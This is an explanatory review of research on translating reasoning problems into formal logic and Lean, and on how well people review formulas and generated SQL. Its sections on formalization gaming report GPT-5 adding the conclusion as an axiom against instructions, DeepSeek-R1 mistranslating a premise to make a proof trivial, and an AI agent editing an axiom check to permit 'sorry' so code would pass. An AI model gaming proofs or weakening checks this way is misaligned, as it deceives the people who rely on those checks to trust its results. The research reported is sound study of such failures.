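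Some errors do not affect the answer. If a proof uses only three of the six formulas, mistakes in the other three do not affect it. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being formalized correctly, the three it uses are all correct about 86% of the time. An Unknown answer is more vulnerable to errors, because a mistake in any premise could be the reason the solver found no proof either way.

The difference between sentences and stories also explains an apparent conflict between two results. In FOLIO, 42.5% of the entries were wrong, yet OpenAI's o3-mini had matched FOLIO's reference formulas for about 80% of individual sentences in an earlier test. Brunello and colleagues reconcile the two with a rough calculation. The audited entries contain about 73 × 6 + 202 = 640 sentences. If each of the 117 wrong entries has exactly one wrong sentence, then 523 of the 640 reference formulas, or 82%,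 are right. A perfect translator would therefore have scored only about 82% against them. So many of the apparent mistakes by o3-mini may have been mistakes in FOLIO. (The earlier test used a different part of FOLIO, but its makers had split the data at random.)

### Do models choose convenient axioms?

The errors so far could all be accidents. But a model that writes both the axioms and the proof could also make a hard problem easy by choosing axioms from which the conclusion follows. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming. They define it as an unfaithful formalization that allows a proof a faithful one would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended it.

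The researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, on 303 problems: 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models wrote their formalizations and proofs in Lean 4. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all. They ran every condition three times.

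In the one-pass setting, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions:

- In the baseline version, the model could choose its answer freely.
- In the directed version, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with True as the target and once with False.
- The nudged version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of how to report failure.

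In the two-stage setting, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. In the second stage, it received this formalization and the English text, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

The table compares the baseline version with the two-stage setting. Accuracy covers only the code that Lean accepted.

| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
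|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO: accepted by Lean | 98.2% | 81.6% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| FOLIO: accuracy | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| Multi-LogiEval: accepted by Lean | 99.3% | 89.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Multi-LogiEval: accuracy | 72.2% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 65.7% |

If rejected code counts as a wrong answer, GPT-5's accuracy on FOLIO falls from about 84% in one pass to 57% in two stages, and DeepSeek-R1's from 82% to 65%.

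The two-stage results also varied more between runs. With one pass, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of FOLIO problems, but with two stages it did so for only 72%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the first stage, where a model might translate the same sentence differently from run to run. For example, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

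This experiment does not show that writing the formalization separately lowers accuracy in general. The model could not return to the first stage when the proof failed, which Kim and colleagues suggest may have encouraged unfaithful changes in the second. The second stage also used a language model, where a pipeline like Logic-LM uses a solver.

### Little gaming in one pass

Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic gaming in the one-pass setting. When a model had to prove a wrong answer, it usually reported failure. If the premises are consistent, a faithful formalization cannot prove both True and False, so they looked for problems where a model had proved both. This happened on 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and prompt version. After they removed eight problems with faulty data, including the seven with contradictory premises, 0 to 4 remained. On Multi-LogiEval, models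 proved both answers on 3 to 11 problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

They also had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formalizations behind 124 wrong answers, and it classified 95 as faithful. A valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer, so these 95 cases need another explanation. The dataset's answer may be wrong, its text may be contradictory or ambiguous, the model may have reported an answer that its proof did not support, or the judge may have missed a mistake. The nudge did have some effect, since the judge found unfaithful formalizations behind 17 of 49 wrong answers (35%) in the nudged version and 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two.

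These figures are only as reliable as the judge. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found six missed errors, as well as false alarms over formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones. In one problem, the judge missed a change of meaning in the conclusion, which was about "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated it with the predicate Adores, as if Max merely liked the design. Its written reasoning mentioned this interpretation and arrived at Uncertain, but its final answer was True, and the correct answer was False.

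### Invented axioms in two stages

In the two-stage setting, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs, despite the instruction to leave the formalization alone. The judge classified 105 of these cases, leaving out two with faulty data:

- in 59, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom;
- in 17, it added common knowledge that the premises did not state;
- in 13, it added a claim with no basis in the premises or in common knowledge;
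- in 12, it added axioms that created a contradiction.

The judge classified two of the remaining four as mistranslations and the other two as faithful. Invented axioms also occur outside puzzles; *Know Your Limits* reports them in formalized legal texts.

GPT-5 seems to invent axioms in response to failed attempts. The 105 cases came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those GPT-5 invented an axiom in some runs but not others. The runs with an invented axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one.

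DeepSeek-R1 changed or added an axiom in only two runs. When it gave a wrong answer, the mistake was in the formalization from the first stage.

For example, one FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A reader has to know that those games took place in Tokyo to draw the conclusion, and a faithful formalization needs an extra rule to connect the place with the event.

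GPT-5 used one predicate for winning in a location and another for winning at an event. It could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it still answered Uncertain and wrote that the axiom was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered True, which is the answer in FOLIO, and the judge did not flag the translation.

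DeepSeek-R1 did better here on final accuracy, although its formalization left out what the premise states. A reviewer would probably have added the missing link between Tokyo and the Olympics, which would have made the assumption visible and left the premise intact.

Comparing the two stages line by line catches changes like GPT-5's, because an axiom that appears only in the second text must have been added. It can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the error was there from the start and the two versions were identical. To find that error, someone has to compare the formula with the English sentence.

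### Hidden axioms and vacuous statements

Mathematicians who use Lean face the same two problems, and some of their tools look for hidden assumptions automatically. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, combine four checks on published proofs:

- a list of every axiom that a proof depends on, which exposes extra axioms and any leftover "sorry";
- a search for forbidden proof commands;
- a test of the statement's negation, to find statements that are vacuous;
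- a score for how well the formal statement matches the English.

An audit of the axioms used in 635 proofs from two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, found none that contained the placeholder "sorry" or an invented axiom. Eleven used a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its small proof checker, which a stricter standard would not allow. But in one test set, the audit scored 15.2% of the statements that DeepSeek's prover had worked on as not matching the English problem. It also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just the test problems with "sorry" where the proofs should have been.

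Listing the axioms is less informative for logic problems than for mathematics. A mathematical proof in Lean normally rests on a few standard axioms, so any other axiom stands out. In the problem about Dana, every premise is an axiom, so an invented one would appear in the list next to the four real ones, and someone would still have to check them against the text.

The list also omits assumptions that are part of the theorem itself, as *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) points out. If the theorem were "If Dana gets a bonus, then Dana gets a bonus", the proof would need no axioms about Dana. The paper's project formalized a result in quantum complexity theory and ran an automatic axiom check on its code. During a repair session, an AI agent added "sorry" to the check's list of permitted axioms so the code would pass. Another audit detected the change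 fourteen minutes later, before it reached the main version.

A vacuous theorem is true only because its conditions can never all be met. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest number of steps after which a sequence repeats. The formal version required that no smaller number worked, but it did not exclude zero, and every sequence matches itself after zero steps. The condition was therefore impossible to satisfy, and a prover could "solve" the problem by deriving a contradiction from it.

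The automatic checkers examined about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five collections and produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about risky constructions, such as subtraction of natural numbers, since Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. For 398 findings, the checkers established an error, for instance by finding a counterexample or proving that the conditions were contradictory. Because some collections overlap, these totals are not error rates.

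A statement can also pass every check for hidden axioms and vacuity but still be narrower than the claim people attach to it. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited a project on fast multiplication of whole numbers. Five of its ten parts had the status "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases in which a constant had a fixed value.

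## Can people find the errors in a formal step?

When a mistranslated formula passes every automatic check, only someone who compares it with the English can catch it. Experiments suggest that people recognize correct formal statements fairly well but accept many wrong ones, and that they feel about as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. They do better when each error is in a single, simple step.

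Few of these experiments used first-order logic. Most used temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, or short logical conditions in computer code.

### Will these rules win the game?

Researchers who build systems on formal logic often call them "interpretable", meaning that people can understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for work on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

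Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults. Thirteen of them counted as familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check computer systems. Each participant saw maps for a game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds time and numbers to "and", "or" and "not". For example, G[0,20](x < 5) means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 20, and F[0,20](x < 5) means that x is below 5 at least once in that period. Participants chose one of three answers:

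- the blue team wins with every plan that follows the rules;
- no plan can follow the rules;
- some plan follows the rules but lets the blue team lose.

Suppose the rules only require a blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and bring it home within 40. A plan can meet both deadlines and still lose the game by taking the robot into the path of a red one. So the third answer is correct, but someone who pictures only a safe route will choose the first.

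On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so anyone who always answered that the rules guarantee a win would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to accept the rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

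People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that ranking people by familiarity and by score gave the same order. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered some ratings because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. The result therefore doesn't show how much a course in logic would help.

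Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented text with English words in place of the symbols, or as decision trees. They liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, though no rule had more than 49 symbols.

Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which formulas need rechecking.

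### Does practice with examples help?

In a follow-up with the same short title, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested a teaching method called active learning. In a similar game, 55 people each judged ten sets of rules, this time choosing only whether the rules always lead to a win or can lead to a loss.

Before answering, participants in two of the three groups had to draw plans that followed the rules. They needed three winning plans to accept the rules or one losing plan to reject them. In one of these groups, the software also checked whether each plan followed the rules.

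Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, and 67% with drawing and feedback. These differences were not significant, although the groups that drew plans spent about twice as long on the task (36 and 40 minutes, against 20). Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but guessing between the two possible answers in this experiment would give 50%. In both experiments, participants did only 12 to 15 percentage points better than random guessing.

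This time, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between sound and faulty rules, so the tendency to accept does not appear in every experiment.

The drawings help explain the mistakes. When the rules were faulty, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that followed the rules than those who answered correctly. They could apply the rules but missed the plan that loses. Three winning plans do not show that every plan wins, because a single losing plan is enough to make the rules faulty. One participant had a good method for finding a losing plan, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the other team to catch it.

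A reviewer can test a formalization in the same way, by looking for a question where the formulas lead to a wrong answer. For example, asking whether Sam gets a bonus reveals the mistaken "and" in Dana's first premise.

### Reading a formula and working out what follows

Siu's participants had to understand the rules and also work out their consequences. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more directly in *Little Tricky Logic*. They asked people to translate short formulas of linear temporal logic into English, and English sentences into formulas. This logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The table shows the share of wrong translations.

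| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met this logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made about half as many errors when reading as when writing, which speaks for letting a model write the formulas and a person review them. Writing first-order logic is hard too. *Identifying and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas* (2026) covers 125,970 attempts by students to formalize exercises, of which 78% were not equivalent to the solution. (This counts every retry, so a student who succeeded on the fourth attempt contributed three failures.)

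Some of the reading errors would lead a reviewer to approve a wrong formula. One formula in the study by Greenman and colleagues meant that if the red light is on now, it will be on again three steps later. Several people read it as a rule that applies at all times, so they would presumably have accepted it as a translation of a sentence with "whenever". About half of the 57 students also missed that "Red until Green" in this logic requires the green light to come on eventually.

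Even specialists overlook such errors. The study began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic. Neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed it.

Older studies of Z, a notation for specifying software, also suggest that recognizing symbols is easier than reasoning with them. As Siu and colleagues summarize them, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) found that students in a verification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations 63%. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z and found that they often relied on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when the formulas referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

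Predicate names such as Nurse and GetsBonus make Dana's formulas readable, but they may also lead a reviewer to check whether a formula sounds plausible instead of whether it matches the sentence. For example, a reviewer might accept "everyone who gets a bonus is a nurse who works nights" because it sounds plausible for a hospital ward.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic did well at matching temporal-logic queries with descriptions of behavior when they used a plain interface and chose from four options. Choosing among options is probably easier than judging one formula alone, because the alternatives draw attention to their differences. Siu and colleagues recommend trying this with reviewers, by showing them several specifications and asking which one is valid.

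The structure of a specification may also affect how well people read it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that people read specifications more accurately and faster when they were divided into several levels instead of written as one long formula. The survey had only 25 participants, all with a technical or scientific background, and the analysis excluded those who scored poorly, so it doesn't show how well people in general read either kind.

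### Comparing a formal condition with plain English

A reviewer of Dana's formulas compares each one with its sentence and leaves the solver to work out what follows from them. Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran the closest test of this skill in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an English description and a logical condition that the function's output should meet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the conditions, and about half of the ones the participants saw were wrong.

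The programmers accepted 74% of the correct conditions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the condition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing such conditions predicted who would do well.

The gap was largest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong condition required it to keep duplicates from the first list and return [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw this condition, 10% rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

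A rough calculation shows what such rates would mean for reviewing formulas. Suppose that 74% of a model's formalizations are right, as with Gemma 4 on FOLIO, and that a reviewer judges them as well as these programmers judged the conditions. Out of 100 formalizations, the result would be:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right formalization | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong formalization | 13 | 13 |

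About 80% of the approved formalizations would be right, which is not much better than the 74% before the review. Of the 32 the reviewer rejected, 19 would already have been right, so a reviewer who edited all of them could introduce more errors than they fixed.

Kaufman and Murali also tested whether comments in plain English help. Overall they didn't, even when the comment described the condition exactly. Accuracy was 63% with no comment and 54% with comments that left out part of the condition. With these partial comments, accuracy was significantly lower than with exact ones, while confidence was significantly higher than with no comment. Tools that paraphrase formulas could therefore mislead their users, because a paraphrase can omit the detail that is wrong.

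Participants who rejected a wrong condition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Conditions with an implication ("if … then") seemed harder to judge than others, although the evidence for this was borderline. If the same is true of first-order logic, it matters a great deal, because most general rules contain an implication.

The researchers then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged five conditions each. They did best on conditions they could compare with the description piece by piece. Eleven of the 50 judgments were wrong, and seven of those relied at least partly on intuition. When participants suspected that a condition was wrong, they often worked through an example that would violate it, but mostly to confirm the suspicion. They were less likely to test a condition this way if they did not already suspect it.

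### Planted errors in school arithmetic

People did much better in an experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025). They gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong operation or a faulty unit conversion. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

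Each student used one of four formats. The first was a chain of thought in plain text. The second presented the same reasoning as interactive text, one step at a time, with colors for the important quantities. The third used pseudo-code, which resembles a computer program, and the fourth used a graph with arrows connecting the quantities.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
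|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. (The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the step and for time, so at least some of these figures are probably misprints.)

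The benefit did not depend on formal notation. Interactive text did nearly as well as pseudo-code, and students' accuracy in judging solutions did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. All three also had features that the plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem next to the solution. Some of these would be easy to add to a display of formulas, for example by giving each predicate the same color as the matching words in the English sentence.

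Readers also struggle to see how the steps in plain text are connected. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 participants which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which others, and they got only 29% right on average. A solver's proof can list these dependencies, so its reader doesn't have to guess them.

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how many items were faulty. The table compares people's accuracy with the score they could have gotten by giving the same answer every time.

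| Experiment | Share of faulty items | Average accuracy | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, robot rules | 50% | 45% | 50% ("always wins") |
| Kaufman and Murali, conditions in code | about 50% | about 61% | about 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, arithmetic | 90% | 73.5% to 85.6% | 90% ("incorrect") |

In the arithmetic experiment, a student who called every solution incorrect would have beaten the average in every group. The share of faulty steps that students identified is more informative, because a student can't find the faulty step just by assuming there is one. Students also had good reason to expect errors after the first few solutions, whereas a reviewer whose model is usually right has less reason to and may become careless.

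The tasks also differ in difficulty. University students know school arithmetic well and can often find a planted error by redoing one calculation. Robot rules can look sensible line by line and still fail because they allow a plan they should exclude. To find that plan, a person has to think about all the plans the rules allow.

Reviewing a translation falls in between. A reviewer can find the reversed "if" in Dana's first premise by comparing one formula with one sentence. But a reviewer who checks WorksNight(dana) against its sentence may see nothing wrong, because the mismatch is visible only when that formula is compared with one that uses WorksNights. If a premise is missing, the reviewer has no formula to inspect.

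The arithmetic results therefore probably overstate how well people can check formulas, and the robot results probably understate how well a reviewer can do so when comparing the formulas with the text sentence by sentence. Kaufman and Murali's task is the most similar, but their participants read Python, which they knew, and few people know first-order logic that well. Even the two logic-trained reviewers of FOLIO disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the formalizations.

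### Reading Lean

There is still little direct evidence on how well people find errors in Lean, although some projects already rely on people to do this. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library of Lean formalizations of research in economics and computation. The library's reviewers see each statement from the original paper next to its Lean version and a language model's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematical notation. The model doesn't see the paper, so it can't copy the original statement.

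The project calls this comparison the key bottleneck, and errors and imprecision at this step are the most common problems it has found so far. For example, a Lean statement may assume something its proof should have established.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets university mathematics students work entirely in ordinary language. A student writes a proof, language models translate it into Lean, and the system shows in plain language how it interpreted each step. A green mark means that Lean verified a claim, and a yellow mark means that it didn't. Guo and colleagues point out that students can trust this feedback only once they have confirmed that the system formalized what they meant.

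Students can compare their proof with a model's paraphrase of the Lean code without learning Lean. But if the paraphrase doesn't show a mistranslation, the student may approve the faulty translation, perhaps with more confidence than before. The system also shows the code for each step in a panel, which helps only those who can read it.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which has not yet been run. Software engineers new to Lean would answer questions about five specifications, each written in Lean and in a second formal language. Some questions would have no answer in the specification, and one specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who rely on what they expect the clause to mean.

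## Do human corrections of the formal step make final answers more accurate?

Finding a mistake in a formula doesn't always improve the answer, because the reviewer may repair it wrongly or also "correct" formulas that were right. The effect on accuracy depends on how often reviewers make each of these errors and on how accurate the system was before the review.

### When review helps and when it hurts

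Suppose a system gives the right answer to a share a of its questions. A reviewer then finds a share d of the errors and repairs a share c of those found, but spoils a share f of the answers that were right. Then:

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)·d·c − a·f

In this invented example, the reviewer finds 70% of the errors, corrects 80% of those, and makes 5% of the right answers wrong. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from a weak system and a strong one.

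| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 224 | 28 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 48 |
| Right after review | 794 | 930 |

The same reviewer raises the weak system's accuracy from 60% to about 79% but lowers the strong system's from 95% to about 93%. The strong system's accuracy falls because it makes few errors for the reviewer to fix, while the reviewer can mistakenly change its many correct answers.

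Review helps if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, so (1 − a)·d·c must be greater than a·f. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)·f gives the break-even condition:

d·c / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side depends on the reviewer and equals 0.56 / 0.05 = 11.2 in this example. The right side is 1.5 for a system with 60% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. This reviewer therefore raises the accuracy of any system that starts below about 92% and lowers it for any system above that.

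A more cautious reviewer, who edits only when sure, can still help the strong system. Such a reviewer might find 40% of the errors, repair 90% of those and spoil 1% of the right answers. The ratio of the share of errors repaired (36%) to the share of right answers spoiled (1%) is then 36, and the system's accuracy rises from 95% to about 96%.

The programmers who judged conditions in code rejected 49% of the wrong conditions and 26% of the correct ones. If they had repaired 80% of the errors they found and made a harmful edit after every wrongful rejection, they would have raised accuracy only for systems that started below 60%. The assumption about harmful edits is pessimistic, because someone who rejects a correct formula may look again and leave it alone, or rewrite it without changing its meaning.

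The rates probably also change with the system. A better model, for example, may make subtler mistakes that are harder to find.

Final accuracy can fall even when every edit is correct. Suppose the model dropped the condition about nights from the first premise in the Dana example, so that all nurses get a bonus, and also left out formula 4, which says that Dana doesn't work weekends. The solver correctly answers True, because Dana is a nurse. A reviewer then restores the condition but overlooks the missing premise. The formalization is now closer to the text, but the solver can no longer prove that Dana works nights, so it wrongly answers Unknown.

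### Editing fragments of a formula

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of such corrections. Its tool translates English requirements into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". Next to the formula, the tool lists phrases from the requirement with the part of the formula each one matches. In a requirement about two grants, for example, it matches "do not hold at the same time" with !(g0 & g1), where ! means "not" and & means "and".

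A user can change, add or delete pairs. The language model then receives the sentence again with the user's pairs and writes a new formula. For the sentence "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model first wrote G(a & b), which means a and b both hold at all times. This is the same mistake as using "and" in Dana's first premise. After the user changed the fragment for "b holds as well" to "-> b", the tool translated the sentence correctly.

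Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a language model, along with the intended formulas. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of the sentences correctly (44%) at the first attempt. By editing pairs, Cosler and colleagues obtained correct formulas for 15 of the other 20, which brought the total to 31 (86%). They needed 1.86 rounds on average and never more than three.

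The remaining five sentences had to do with:

- an event that must not happen again after another one;
- the technical operator "releases";
- something that holds in every fifth step;
- a condition that may fail if it recovers within two steps;
- a limit of two steps on how long something may be false.

Someone had to translate these by hand, so the tool did not remove the need for a person who can write the logic.

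The researchers made the edits themselves, on sentences they already knew were translated wrongly. This design fixed d at 1 and f at 0 in the formula above, so the experiment measured only c, which was 15/20, or 75%. A reviewer with the same repair rate who found half of the errors and spoiled 5% of the right translations would have raised accuracy from 44% to about 63%.

The editors also had to know what the experts meant, because at least nine of the sentences were ambiguous and a translation counted as right only if it matched the expert's intention. One expert wrote that b "must hold in the next two steps" and meant that b holds now or in the next step, but the tool's formula required b to hold exactly two steps later.

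Another test, which involved no human corrections, used 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom, a weaker open model, had not. When Bloom received Codex's pairs, it translated four of the sentences correctly. Better fragments therefore helped, but Bloom still wrote a wrong formula for the other seven.

Better examples in the prompt also raised the number of correct first translations, from 16 to 21. But Cosler and colleagues took four examples from the test sentences and left them in the test. Three of these had failed before, so they may account for most of the gain.

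All these scores measure translation accuracy. The experiment had no questions for a solver to answer, so it doesn't show whether the corrections would have made final answers more accurate.

### A simulated reviewer and 24 real ones

Research on databases comes closer to measuring final answers. A language model can translate a question into SQL, the formal language most databases accept, and the database then runs the query by fixed rules, much as a solver works from formulas. The query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one asked.

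*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called STEPS that lets people correct such queries without knowing SQL. STEPS splits a query into clauses and uses fixed rules to describe each clause in English. For example, SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". The descriptions appear in the order the database carries out the steps.

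If a step is wrong, the user rewrites its description. STEPS uses fixed rules for simple changes, such as replacing a column name. For more complicated ones, a small language model writes a new clause from the user's description. STEPS then inserts the clause into the query without regenerating the rest, so an edit is less likely to damage correct clauses.

The researchers first tested STEPS with a script that simulated a user and had access to the correct query. The script compared the generated query with the correct one clause by clause, then deleted the descriptions of unneeded clauses, added missing descriptions and replaced wrong ones. On Spider, a standard collection of database questions, this raised the share of correct queries from 57.6% to 97.9%. The best system they list that works without human help reached 80.5%.

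When a stronger model wrote the first queries, the researchers also checked whether the queries returned the right results. The share that did, which is equivalent to final accuracy, rose from 65.7% to 97.3% after correction. Perfect corrections to the formal step can therefore make final answers much more accurate, at least for a model that often makes mistakes. The remaining errors came from STEPS itself. In one case, the small model turned a correct description into a filter on individual records when the query needed a filter on groups.

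Then 24 people used STEPS and two other tools, MISP and DIY. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics, and four were fluent. They had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. With MISP, they answered questions about the query, and with DIY, they chose replacements for parts of the query from drop-down menus.

| | MISP | DIY | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
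| Tasks completed correctly | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Share of completed tasks that were right | 57% | 68% | 86% |

Participants with little or no knowledge of SQL did about as well as the experts.

Real users' accuracy was 86%, well below the simulated user's 97.9%, even though the 86% leaves out the tasks they skipped or didn't reach. Counting those tasks as failures, people using STEPS got 71% right. Tian and colleagues explain that the simulated user notices every error and always describes the right correction. Real people overlook errors, and some participants didn't say which table they meant when several had a column with the same name.

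The simulated user probably also wrote in a style that suited the system. STEPS's own rules generated its corrections, and a paraphrasing program reworded them. The small model's training data was made with the same rules and program. People describe steps in their own words, which may be harder for the model to interpret.

With a simulated reviewer, d is set to 1, and f is close to 0 because the script never objects to a correct clause. Such a test therefore measures how well a system carries out correct edits. Brunello and colleagues also used a simulated reviewer in their work on FOLIO. Only an experiment with real reviewers can measure how many errors people find and how many they introduce.

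The experiment with real users had no condition in which participants accepted the first query without correcting it, so it shows that STEPS worked better than the rival tools but not how much the corrections helped. Participants also could not edit the SQL directly, which the experts among them might have preferred.

### How many first queries were already right?

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later system from some of the same researchers, gives part of the missing information. It keeps the editable descriptions. It also highlights a table or column in the database when a user points at it in a description, and shows the result up to a given step when the user clicks on that step.

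The paper's example is a question about flights in the first quarter of 2022. The generated query keeps only the records for January and doesn't filter by year. The user changes the month filter to "between January and March" and adds a step for the year, and the system updates the query.

In a test with 30 people, participants answered 85% of completed tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56% with MISP and 67% with DIY. SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of the assigned tasks, and participants got about 5.6 of the eight assigned tasks right, or 70%, a gain of about 22 percentage points. Tian and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 48% to 85%, but the 85% leaves out tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach.

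The other two tools' first queries were also right about half the time. Someone who accepted every first query unread could expect about four right answers out of eight, assuming ten minutes was enough to enter all eight questions. Participants averaged 1.6 right answers with MISP and 3.5 with DIY. By this rough calculation, SQLucid was the only one of the three tools that did better than accepting every first query. Reviewing takes time, and any question a reviewer doesn't reach before the deadline lowers the tool's score.

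Users of SQLucid rated their confidence in the final queries at 6.4 out of 7 on average, although 15% of the completed tasks were wrong.

The first author also completed 100 tasks alone and raised accuracy from 49% to 89%, which shows what someone who knows the system well can achieve. Even so, five tasks failed because of a misunderstanding. Correcting a formal step can require knowing the data as well as the language. In one of the five tasks, the question was about French citizens, and the query used "French" where the database contained "France".

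People who can read the code may not need special correction tools. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes a controlled study of different ways to find and repair mistakes in generated SQL. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's summary in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a step-by-step view, a diagram and a dialogue did not significantly improve accuracy or speed compared with editing the query directly.

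### Do people still improve on stronger models?

The models used in STEPS and SQLucid made many errors for people to fix. The break-even condition is harder to meet with a more accurate model, and two newer studies of SQL suggest that people may not always meet it.

Ipeirotis and Zheng compared checking a model's SQL queries with writing queries by hand. Twenty people who knew SQL each worked on 12 tasks. Half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could edit, and the other half wrote their own queries. The people with GPT-4o took 31% less time per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote by hand.

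With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. The two groups produced about the same number of right answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 by hand. The comparison does show that people who can write a correct query don't necessarily end up with one when they start from a model's draft. Whether people improved GPT-4o's queries is unknown, because no group used them unedited.

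Many of the wrong queries ran normally and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict whether the answer was right.

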